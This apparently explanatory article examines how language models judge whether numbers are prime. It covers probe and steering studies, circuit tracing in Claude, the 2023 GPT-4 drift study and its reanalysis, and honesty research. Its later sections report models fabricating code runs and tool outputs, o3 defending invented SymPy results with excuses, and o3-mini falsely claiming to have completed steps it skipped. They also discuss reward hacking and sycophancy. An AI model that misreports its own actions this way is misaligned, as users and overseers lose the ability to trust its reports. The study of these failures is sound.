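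Cox and colleagues suggest that the probe does worse on logic puzzles because the models work out those answers while reasoning. The averages fit this explanation, but the results for individual models fit it poorly. Reasoning improved Gemma 2 9B's puzzle score the most, by 24 points, yet the probe's AUC on the puzzles was also highest for that model, at 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning, and the probe's AUC was lowest for it, at 0.688. Perhaps the smaller model had no clear answer for the probe to detect because it could barely do the puzzles.

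The last two columns come from tests on 50 correct answers per model and task. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "...", the model usually gave the same answer. When they replaced it with reasoning that implied the opposite, the model changed its answer far more often. Contrary text can therefore overturn an answer the model has already committed to. This makes the answer about 91 harder to explain, since a correct list of divisors ought to overturn a premature "prime" at least some of the time.

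### Steering the model to the wrong answer

A probe can predict an answer without having found anything that causes it. To test for causation, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the residual stream at every token after the prompt:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no", and they tried values from −20 to 20. They steered only questions that the model had answered correctly, so any changed answer was an error. For comparison, they also steered with random vectors of the same length as w and at right angles to it.

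Steering along w changed more answers than random steering in every model and task. Random steering also changed answers, but its effect levelled off at around half of them, as expected if the model were guessing between two options. Random steering affected the two largest models least.

The written reasoning often changed along with the answer. Asked about the footballer Lionel Messi, the unsteered model stated a true premise and answered correctly. When steered with α = 8, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the opposite answer. Cox and colleagues call this false support "confabulation", a word that Kim and colleagues use for something else.

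Other steered answers resemble the one about 91. Gemma 2 2B was told that limes are the cheapest fruit at a stand, then asked whether it was plausible that limes are the cheapest. It wrote that limes are the cheapest and that papayas cost more, but concluded that the statement was implausible. In another answer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B correctly worked out that a sports car was older than both a jeep and a wagon, then agreed that the sports car was the newest.

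The researchers had GPT-5-mini judge whether each steered answer contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its premises. In a random sample of 200 answers, the judge found that 47 (23.5%) had only a false premise ("false support"), 40 (20%) had only a conclusion that did not follow ("non-entailment"), and 108 (54%) had both faults. Cox and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for answers with both. The judge labelled the other five answers sound, which must be a mistake because they were all wrong. When it classified the same 200 answers again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

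We can't infer from these shares how often each error occurs in ordinary use, because the sample pools different models, tasks and steering strengths, and stronger steering produced more answers with both faults. One such answer, at α = 12, contained the non-word "choyevness".

The cases of non-entailment are also hard to interpret because the researchers steered at every token, including those of the final answer. The word "implausible" at the end of the answer about limes may result from a direct push towards "no" at that point, rather than from an early commitment that persisted through the correct reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest switching the steering off before the final phrase, which they have not yet tried. The objection applies less to the cases of false support because the invented premise comes before the verdict.

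Even without that problem, the experiment would show only that a push in this direction can produce such errors, not that ordinary errors arise this way. The researchers think w represents a general concept such as implausibility, rather than anything as specific as "my answer is no", and that this concept determines the answer once the model applies it to the question. By analogy, a model might represent 91 as the kind of number that looks prime, since it is odd, does not end in 5 and is missing from the usual times tables. This is a guess, and nobody has tested it with a probe.

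### Reasoning models

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models mostly form their answers while writing.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found much stronger signs of early commitment in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the decision whether to call a tool, an outside program that the model can run. Before the models began reasoning, probes predicted that decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions. The prediction became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The decision read at the start matched the one read at the end more than 80% of the time.

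At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of steering. Steering derived from an unrelated true/false task reversed none. The original steering reversed fewer of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model answered without reasoning first, so its written reasoning did not protect it.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Normally the model replied that it could not play the song. Under steering, it still wrote that the request was about music, not volume, but then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. As in the answer about limes, the model kept the true premise but drew a conclusion that did not follow from it.

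The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The prompt often shows whether a suitable tool is available, so a model could settle that question early and still need its reasoning to solve a puzzle. Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept steering the model while it wrote, so their reversals may be partly due to steering's direct effect on the final decision.

### When reasoning entrenches a first guess

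In people, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence so that it fits what they already believe is known as confirmation bias. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for something similar in Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, without probes or steering. They gave each model multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities it assigned to the options before any reasoning as a stand-in for its initial belief. They measured the strength of that belief by normalised entropy,

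H = −(1 / log n) Σ P(A_i) log P(A_i),

where n is the number of options and P(A_i) is the probability of option i. H is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 if it spreads it evenly.

Their most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When its initial belief was strong, the model wrote shorter reasoning that more often supported its first choice and devoted less text to ruling out the alternatives. When it assigned a high probability to a wrong answer, reasoning seldom corrected it. Overall, its accuracy fell slightly when it reasoned first, from 71.1% to 69.0%. These are correlations, so another explanation is possible. A model may be confidently wrong mainly where it lacks the knowledge that would correct it, in which case even unbiased reasoning would not help.

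On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, reasoning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.7% to 34.3% and OLMo2-7B's from 24.4% to 52.8%. Wan and colleagues think such tasks are less prone to confirmation bias because they rely on formal rules. Testing whether a number is prime also relies on formal rules, and GPT-4 made far fewer errors on the 500 primes when it wrote out its steps.

Longer reasoning may make matters worse when the answer is a fact that a model can't work out. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. For most models, more reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy, and for several it led to more hallucinations. These came mainly from questions that the model had previously declined to answer, which accounted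 for 95.0% of the new hallucinations for GPT-OSS 20B on SimpleQA.

The researchers also read GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning. In one case it had to give the year in which someone received an honour. It abstained when it reasoned only a little, but with more reasoning it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. It referred to a CV and a list of names that it had no means of consulting.

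Zhao and colleagues then located the point in the reasoning where the final wrong answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts, it appeared at 68.2% and 26.3%. They take this as a sign of confirmation bias.

However, these percentages are positions relative to the length of the reasoning, which was more than eight times as long at high effort on SimpleQA. Even at exactly eight times the length, 17.2% of the longer reasoning is about three times as many tokens as 45.7% of the shorter, so the model probably did not reach its wrong answer any sooner. The share of the reasoning that came after the answer rose from about 54% to about 83%, and there the model kept repeating the answer, often with invented details. The two sets of wrong answers also cover different questions,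 since the model attempted more questions at high effort. The figures therefore support the claim that longer reasoning can entrench a wrong answer, but not that it makes the model settle on one earlier.

Two of the 14 models, however, hallucinated less with more reasoning, mostly because they declined to answer more often. These were Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

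### Tracing the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A probe that finds an answer inside a model can't show how the model arrived at it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, had released the year before. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", components that each tend to become active for one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they mapped how features influenced one another and the output. They then checked the map by suppressing or boosting those features in the original model.

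When Claude added 36 and 59, the map showed two computations running side by side. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other found the last digit using something like a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it did not appear in the map. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations that people had written.

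The divisors in an answer may not show how the model decided whether the number is prime. If separate computations produce "prime" and "7 × 13", they can disagree, and the model may write both.

Claude also sometimes chose a later word in advance and wrote towards it. When the first line of a rhyming couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found planned words in about half the poems they examined. This is evidence that Claude can commit to a word before writing it, even without steering, although choosing a rhyme is very different from judging whether a number is prime.

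In another test, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate such a cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The map showed Claude dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. In radians, the true value is about 0.755, which would give 3.78. When the researchers changed the user's figure, Claude changed its reasoning to arrive at the new one. In an easier problem that required the square root of 64, it computed 8 whatever the user suggested. The false cosine is a clear example of false support, because Claude derived the premise from the conclusion. Sycophancy may have played a part, but the method could not show why Claude relied on the user's figure.

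Lindsey and colleagues also studied why a model answers a question at all instead of replying that it doesn't know. In Claude, features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question. When asked which sport an unknown person named Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could not say. For Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppressed the default, and Claude answered "Basketball". When the researchers boosted these features for Batkin, Claude named a sport apparently at random, in some cases chess.

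The same features can misfire without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known entity" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. His name seems to have been familiar enough to trigger an answer, even though Claude lacked the information to give a correct one. This account is incomplete, because boosting the features for unknown names did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity.

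Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. Their results show that these mechanisms exist in one model on particular prompts, but not how common they are in that model or whether other models have them. The contrast between GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-4B is a reason not to assume that other models do, even when both are reasoning models. The method was also too slow for long chains of thought. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours to analyze.

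### Studies of primes inside models

None of these experiments examined a model's internal representations as it called a composite number prime. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) comes closer, with evidence that a language model's representations of numbers contain a direction separating primes from composites. This direction is at an angle of 68.8° to the direction for size, while the direction separating odd from even numbers is at 88.8° to the size direction, almost a right angle. The researchers attribute the smaller angle to composites becoming more common as numbers grow. The finding suggests that a model may hold some information about primality mixed with information about size, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information when asked whether 91 is prime.

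*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a test in which a model received a secret hint with the answer to a question such as which number is the 9973rd prime. When the researchers asked about shortcuts, the model claimed in one reply to have used algorithms and precomputed tables of primes. A second system, trained to describe the model's internal activity in words, reported in several cases that the model was using a hint it had not mentioned. The model gave a false account of its method, as Claude did with addition, but here the number came from the hint.

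To test the explanation for 91 directly, researchers could collect composite numbers whose divisors a model lists correctly before judging whether the number is prime. They could then check whether a probe on the model's activations before the first divisor predicts which numbers it will call prime. Steering the activations, but stopping before the verdict, would show whether the early state causes the error or only accompanies it.

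## The study that reported GPT-4 had lost the ability to recognise primes

Soon after Zhang and colleagues published their 500 primes, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) used the same numbers in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* to test whether GPT-4 was changing. OpenAI updates its models after release, but it kept the March and June 2023 versions available to developers. The researchers asked both versions whether each number was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

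Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was in decline, which some users had suspected for months. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes headlines about whether ChatGPT was "getting dumber" and mentions other reports that it was. Zou told the magazine that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. OpenAI had acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse while most of its measures improved.

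Chen and colleagues offered a narrower explanation, that the models had begun to respond differently to the instruction to think step by step. When asked whether 17077 is prime, the March version of GPT-4 wrote out a four-step plan and correctly concluded that it is. The June version wrote only "No". Its answers to the 500 questions averaged 3.8 characters, down from 821 in March.

In March, GPT-3.5 tended to contradict itself by first answering "No" and then concluding that 17077 is prime. Chen and colleagues counted the first word as the answer, so they marked these responses wrong. In June, the model reasoned before answering, so some of its apparent improvement came from the change in order.

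### What happened with composite numbers

Every number in the test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime". In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added 500 composite numbers from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. Each was the product of two primes, and they left out any with a factor below 30 so that a model could not spot a composite from its last digit.

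The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these numbers prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were "equally awful" at the task and that only their usual guess had changed. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires mostly in its long initial training, from its behaviour, which post-training can change easily and often. In their view, the study found a change in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability.

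They also read the March version's reasoning. For 19997, it correctly listed the odd primes up to 139 as the divisors to test, then stated that none of them divides the number, without showing any divisions. This may explain why it tended to answer "prime". Trial division identifies a number as composite only by finding a divisor, so a model that writes out the procedure but skips the divisions will naturally end with "prime".

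Kapoor told Scientific American that the cause might instead be later post-training data that happened to contain fewer primes and more composites. Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thought OpenAI might have shortened the model's answers about primes as a side effect of making it more cautious. Both were speculating, since OpenAI would not discuss how it had trained the model.

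The reanalysis also weakens an earlier result. Zhang and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to work step by step cut its errors on these primes from 374 to 37. Errors would have fallen just as much if GPT-4 had switched from usually guessing "not prime" to usually guessing "prime", without getting any better at telling primes from other numbers.

### Divisions that GPT-4 wrote down but got wrong

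Chen and colleagues later published a second answer about 19997, in which the March version of GPT-4 wrote a quotient for every odd prime up to 139. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that a remainder for each divisor would be clear evidence of reasoning, and this answer comes close to that. But five of the 33 quotients are wrong by more than 0.2. For example, it gave 19997 ÷ 31 as 645.39, when the correct value is about 645.06. None of these errors changed the verdict, because 19997 is prime and none of the divisions gives a whole number.

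Such errors can matter, as in GPT-4's answer about 4323. It correctly divided 4323 by 3 to get 1441 and by 11 to get 393. Both divisions are exact, so either one proves that 4323 is composite. But GPT-4 wrote "with a remainder" after each, as it did after every other division in the answer, and concluded that 4323 is prime.

### Why the balanced test gave 84% and 51%

In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites to the 500 primes. GPT-4's accuracy on the combined set was 84% in March and 51% in June. This drop is much smaller than the original one but still looks substantial.

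The June figure is about what a model would score if it almost always answered "composite". If GPT-4 still got 2.4% of the primes right and identified every composite correctly, it would score 51.2%. The March figure is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, because a model that nearly always says "prime" should also score about 50%.

The choice of composites could explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors, but the later set included some, such as 4323, which is 3 × 11 × 131. Most composites have a small factor, and a model can detect many such composites without division.

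The 19,000 whole numbers from 1,001 to 20,000 include 2,094 primes and 16,906 composites. Of the composites, 11,400 end in an even digit or 5. A model that called only those composite and the rest prime would classify every prime and 67.4% of the composites correctly. The table compares this rule with three others. "Hard composites" are those with no factor below 30.

| Rule | Primes | Random composites | Half primes, half random composites | Half primes, half hard composites | All whole numbers from 1,001 to 20,000 |
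|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 89.0% |
| Always answer "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 11.0% |
| Answer "composite" only if the last digit is even or 5 | 100% | 67.4% | 83.7% | 50% | 71.0% |
| The same, but also if the digit sum is divisible by 3 | 100% | 82.4% | 91.2% | 50% | 84.3% |

If the added composites were a random draw from the range, the last-digit rule would score 83.7%, almost exactly GPT-4's 84%. On Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, the rule would answer "prime" every time, which is nearly what they observed. It would also call 4323 prime. Both results therefore fit a model that ruled out numbers by their last digit and guessed "prime" for the rest. This does not prove that GPT-4 worked this way, since other mixtures of right and wrong answers also add up to 84%.

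A single accuracy figure depends on the mix of numbers in the test. If q is the share of primes, and a_p and a_c are the accuracies on primes and composites, then

accuracy = q · a_p + (1 − q) · a_c.

If GPT-4's accuracy on primes was the same in both versions of the paper, its scores on the balanced set imply that its accuracy on composites was about 70% in March and nearly 100% in June. For whole numbers in general, q is 0.11, and the formula gives an overall accuracy of about 73% for March and 89% for June. The same two models could therefore have led to a headline about a collapse on primes or one about a marked improvement on whole numbers, even though the June model hardly distinguished between primes and composites. Reporting accuracy on primes and composites separately would have prevented both headlines.

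### Evidence that something else had changed

Another task in the later version suggests that at least some of the March model's written steps were real working. A happy number is one that eventually reaches 1 when you repeatedly replace it with the sum of the squares of its digits, as in 19 → 82 → 68 → 100 → 1. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many happy numbers there were in a short interval. When told to reason step by step, it got 83.6% right in March and 35.2% in June, when it usually answered that there was only one.

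When it wasn't asked for steps, GPT-4 got 27.0% right in March and 32.0% in June. Its quick answers had not become worse, but asking for steps had almost stopped helping. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that GPT-4 had become less responsive to instructions. It is also compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, because a model may still have an ability that it no longer uses on request. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that, for a user whose prompts have stopped working, the effect can be much the same as if the ability were lost.

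The results on computer code support the distinction more directly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June programs passed the tests.

### What a fair primality test needs

A fair test would use equal numbers of primes and composites with no small factors. For example, 1147 is 31 × 37 and 1151 is prime, but neither the last digit nor the digit sum shows which is which. Small numbers are unsuitable because the smallest composite with no factor below 30 is 961. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which studied the numbers models pick when given a free choice, had this problem. Of the 16 odd composites below 100 that are not multiples of 5, 13 are multiples of 3, so the researchers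 could not tell whether a model preferred primes or merely avoided multiples of 3.

The wording of the questions should vary too. If half ask "Is it prime?" and half ask "Is it composite?", a habit of answering "No" no longer favours one kind of number. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor listed sensitivity to prompts as one of three hard problems in testing language models, because a result may reflect the prompt and not the model.

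*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example of how little the question itself may matter. An open model was instructed to answer yes or no first and to give a factorisation if the answer was no. It answered that 10463 is not prime because it is 103 × 101, but 103 × 101 is 10403, and 10463 is prime. The model gave the same factorisation in response to a nonsensical sentence that contained "10463 prime number" but asked nothing. Testing a model with a few prompts like this would help to show whether it is assessing the number or only completing a familiar pattern.

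Researchers should also record the opening and final verdicts separately, since GPT-3.5's answers in March 2023 often contained both "No" and "prime". They should ask each question several times to compare differences between versions with the ordinary variation between runs. Chen and colleagues did this for a set of opinion questions. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, while two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of the questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%.

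Researchers should test a model both with and without tools, because a model that can execute code only has to write a short program. They should also record the exact version when they run the test. Gasarch asked the chatbot for its version only later, and it gave the one he was using by then.

The test also needs some divisibility questions whose true answer is "Yes", which Zhang and colleagues' experiment lacked. Researchers could ask whether 31 divides 1147, which it does, and whether it divides 1151, which it doesn't. A model that always answers "No" would get one question in each such pair wrong.

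### Results for newer models

No one seems to have published a large test of this kind on the chat models of 2026. *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025), a small study from the turn of 2025, is the closest. It tested OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot on 25 numbers, three times each. The reasoning model o1 did about as well on primes as on basic arithmetic, while the other four did markedly worse.

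At least 17 of the 25 numbers are prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored at least 68%. Gemini, Claude and Copilot scored between 53% and 64% on the advanced calculations in the same study and only slightly better on primes, so they may have done little better than if they had always answered "prime".

The models' errors suggest that they relied partly on recognition. They often failed on large primes, but not on famous ones of the form 2^p − 1, whatever their size. They also often mistook composites of a similar form for primes, such as 2²⁷ − 1, which must be composite because 27 is. In *Large Language Models in Numberland*, an earlier account of the test, Rahman (2025) says that he copied some of the long primes from Wikipedia, so the models may well have seen them in training. He used the companies' ordinary web applications and did not forbid the models to run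 code for the primality questions. The list of models gives Claude's version as Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released several weeks after the tests.

Other recent results mix primality with different skills. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had GPT-5 write 100 questions on primality, divisibility, common divisors, simple equations and similar topics. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 got 97% of the whole set right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90% and the older Claude 3 Haiku 38%. In *BeyondBench* (2025), which includes a task on sequences of primes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90%. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 46%, although its answers averaged about 15,500 tokens, 21 times as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

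Factoring a large number is much harder than recognising that it is composite, even for models built for the purpose. *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026) describes networks trained to factor products of two primes. When the prime factors had 16 binary digits, and so were below 65,536, the system solved about 15.5% of the test problems. When they had 24 binary digits or more, the networks made negligible progress within the short training runs, but still predicted about 73% of the digits correctly. The researchers calculate that a network can reach this level without factoring, by copying digits it has been shown, using the fact that large primes are odd, and keeping neighbouring digits consistent with the multiplication.

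## The prime number that o3 said it had computed

GPT-4 made a false claim about a number when it invented factors for 9677. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes a model that often made false claims about its own actions. Transluce tested an early version of o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. This version could only read and write text, but it often claimed to have taken other actions, most often running computer code.

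### The conversation about the prime

A user asked o3 for a random prime number, and o3 gave a long number. Long primes are hard to guess. Among 100-digit numbers, only about one in 230 is prime. When the user questioned the number, o3 claimed overwhelming statistical evidence that it was prime. The claim is plausible because the usual primality tests for very long numbers use repeated random trials, each of which makes a mistake less likely.

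o3 had no tool for running programs, but when pressed for details, it wrote that it had checked the number with SymPy, a mathematics package for the programming language Python. It also made up the program's output, including timings.

The number was divisible by 3, so any sensible primality program would have rejected it at once. o3 then conceded that the number was not prime but still claimed to have run the code. It first blamed a typing error. It then claimed that it had generated a real prime but lost it through a clipboard glitch, and that it could not recover the prime because it had already closed the interpreter, the program that runs Python code.

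ChatGPT apologised when Stoughton challenged it about 8, but o3 kept making excuses that supported its original story about the code, and each was harder to check than the one before.

### How Transluce searched, and what it counted

Transluce collected more than 1,000 conversations with o3. People wrote some of the prompts, and AI agents instructed to draw out false claims wrote others. The researchers searched the transcripts with Docent, their own tool, which uses a language model to find and group specified behaviour, and counted 352 instances in which o3 made up details about code it had supposedly run. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run the code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer.

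Many of the prompts were meant to provoke the problem, so these counts do not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter it. Comparisons between models are more informative. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini also claimed to have used a code tool they did not have, and the reasoning models as a group made such claims more often than the GPT models.

*o3 Is a Lying Liar* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collects similar inventions that users reported after o3's release. When one user was looking for a place to eat oatmeal, o3 claimed to have phoned a café several times within 8 seconds. When another asked for the sources of a statistic, o3 cited private chats and question sessions it said it had attended in person. Peter Wildeford counted three clear inventions in about ten hours of use, including a draft email in which o3 wrote that he had done something he had not. These are anecdotes,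 and people are more likely to post about striking failures than uneventful use.

### Why a false report is harder to check

The user can test whether a number is prime without trusting the model, but only the operator's records could confirm that the model ran SymPy. A real program output and an invented one may look identical to the user.

The user in Transluce's conversation could doubt o3's story only because the number was not prime. If o3 had happened to write a prime, the number would have passed every check, but the report of the SymPy run would still have been false. A false report is sometimes easy to spot because it describes something impossible, like the phone calls. More often it describes something the model could have done with the right tools, and many versions of ChatGPT do have a code tool.

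Asking again in a new session, as Zhang and colleagues did with GPT-4's factors, does not help much either, because the new session has no record of whether the model ran a program in the old one.

False reports of actions also differ from Claude's false account of how it adds. Claude described an internal computation that it may be unable to observe, whereas running a program is a separate event in which the model sends a request to a tool and gets a response.

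### A false assurance about 6,340,427

Halstead and Westover found a related failure in which part of the model's reasoning was visible. They gave o3-mini a short program for factorising 6,340,427 and told it to carry out every step by hand, then state whether it had skipped any.

The program divides by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and would have found a factor at the 1,860th divisor, because 6,340,427 = 1861 × 3407. o3-mini consistently found no factors. In the clearest example, the summary of its reasoning showed it trying a few checks, noting that it had skipped steps, and then deciding to tell the user the opposite. Halstead and Westover say they picked this example because it was so blatant, but that the prompt often produced the same false assurance.

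The program contained a comment that wrongly described the number as prime. With the comment removed, o3-mini still called the number prime almost every time but claimed much less often to have completed the search, so the two false claims could vary separately.

They suspect a training method called deliberative alignment. In its second stage, a model answers prompts and a grading model scores how well each answer follows OpenAI's written rules. The grader receives the answer but not the reasoning, so it cannot tell whether the model followed a procedure the user demanded. An answer that claims the model followed it may therefore score higher than one that admits a shortcut.

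OpenAI trained o1-preview, an early version of o1, without this second stage, which allowed a rough test. Halstead and Westover ran both models about 30 times on each of five versions of the prompt. The table leaves out runs in which the model did neither thing or a usage limit interrupted it.

| Version of the prompt | o1-preview: admitted / false assurance | o1: admitted / false assurance |
|---|---|---|
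| Code gives a false expected output | 19 / 3 | 0 / 9 |
| The same, with a more precise final question | 19 / 9 | 0 / 30 |
| Code comment calls the number prime | 11 / 12 | 1 / 26 |
| No hint | 3 / 15 | 0 / 30 |
| No hint, answer in two labelled parts | 8 / 22 | 2 / 28 |

In total, o1-preview admitted the shortcut 60 times and gave a false assurance 61 times, while o1 admitted it 3 times and gave a false assurance 123 times. The post's text gives much lower rates of false assurance, 6.7% for o1-preview and 27% for o1, which roughly match only the first row. In both sets of figures, o1 gave false assurances far more often than o1-preview.

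This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because, as Halstead and Westover acknowledge, o1 may have had other training too. The third and fourth versions differ only in the false comment, and both models gave slightly more false assurances without it, which is the opposite of the effect Halstead and Westover describe in o3-mini. So their idea that a hint encourages a false report by making the model surer of its answer may not hold beyond o3-mini.

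They also suggest that working through some 2,500 divisors by hand is such an odd request that the model may treat it as an invitation to pretend. OpenAI's rules let a user's later instruction override some earlier ones, including the one against lying.

### Four proposed causes

Transluce proposed several causes for o3's behaviour. One is that OpenAI rewarded correct final answers without checking how the model reached them. Such a reward would favour guessing over admitting ignorance, and pretending to run code might even help on some training problems by making the model work through the steps. OpenAI (2025) confirms in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety document released with them, that it trained both models with large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) on chains of thought. This is consistent with Transluce's explanation but does not show exactly what OpenAI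 rewarded.

Results on questions about people fit the part about guessing. Willison (2025) reproduces OpenAI's figures for its internal test PersonQA, on which o3 scored 0.59 for accuracy and 0.33 for hallucination, against 0.47 and 0.16 for o1. If these are shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a right answer nor a hallucinated one 37% of the time, and o3 only 8%. o3 gave more right answers and more hallucinated ones, as one would expect of a model that abstains less. This doesn't explain why a model would invent a SymPy run as well as guess.

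A second proposal is that o3 was trained to use tools and then run without them. OpenAI's system card describes o3 as using Python within its chain of thought, so when it had tools, its reports of running Python would often have been true. Later results from Claude, described below, show that models can behave very badly when a request calls for a missing tool. But o1 and o3-mini made the same false claims, so the missing tool cannot be the whole cause unless they were also trained with a code tool.

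The software removes a model's earlier reasoning from its input between turns, so when the user asks how o3 found the prime, the input includes the number o3 gave but not the reasoning that led to it. o3 may therefore be unable to give a true account. The removal is a fact, but its effect on false reports is conjecture. Even without a record, a model could say that it has none. And o3-mini skipped its steps and denied skipping them within a single answer, while its reasoning was still available to it.

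The last candidate explanation is sycophancy, which might account for how the story began. A user who asks which program found the prime implies that there was one, and the model may accept that. Sycophancy seems the weakest of the four explanations once the user starts objecting, since an agreeable model should then have admitted that there was no program. o3 agreed with the user about the number but kept defending its story.

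None of the four has been proven to be a cause of the conversation about the prime, and they could easily work together. A developer could test some of them with little effort by leaving the earlier reasoning in place for half of the conversations, or supplying a code tool in half, and counting the false reports. Changing the reward would require training the model again.

### Whether to call it lying

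Mowshowitz thinks "lying" is the right word. He considers o3's inventions a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. He takes some comfort in how implausible the inventions are, since nobody will believe in the phone calls, and in how the plan to make something up sometimes appears openly in the model's reasoning. He quotes a user who gave o3 a hard puzzle and read in its reasoning that it should fabricate an answer to satisfy the user.

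A commenter on his post disagreed about part of the evidence. o3 had told this commenter that it spent a weekend reading some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. The claim could not fool anyone, and o3 had nothing to gain from it, but a person given the same task might have said it truthfully. The commenter called this improvisation, meaning that the model was producing what a human in its position would plausibly say. The commenter conceded that the laptop and the phone calls were less clear, since a user who believed those stories might rate the answer more highly.

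*It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* makes the more general point that lying is only one of many ways to say something untrue. Its author once absent-mindedly gave a weight of 240 instead of 140 at a driving-licence office, which was untrue but not a lie. This makes lies hard to count. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes AI agents that emailed charities and others, and reports that most of the messages contained "factual errors, hallucinations, or possibly lies, depending on what you think counts". The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

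Under a workable definition from Anthropic's alignment researchers, a model lies when it generates statements it believes to be false. Showing that a model lied therefore takes evidence that it believed its answer was false, not just that the answer was wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise separates honesty from accuracy, and finds that larger models are more accurate but not more honest.

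There is such evidence for o3-mini, because its reasoning summary mentioned the skipped steps before its answer denied skipping them. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* reports something similar about o1-preview. When asked for a brownie recipe with online references, o1-preview acknowledged in its reasoning that it could not open web addresses, but did not tell the user. "Lying" seems a fair description of these two cases. The conversation about the prime is less clear. o3 wrote a false story and stuck to it, but we can't tell from the conversation whether anything in the model registered that no code had run. "Fabrication" describes what o3 did in either case.

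### What system cards reported in 2026

Anthropic's system cards include a test similar to Transluce's, with requests that require a tool the model does not have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 invented nothing in 35.1% of its answers and its successor, Opus 4.6, in only 26.0%. Earlier models often wrote both a call to the missing tool and a made-up result, as if a database had replied. Mythos Preview reached 84.8%, usually by stating that it lacked the tool and offering an alternative.

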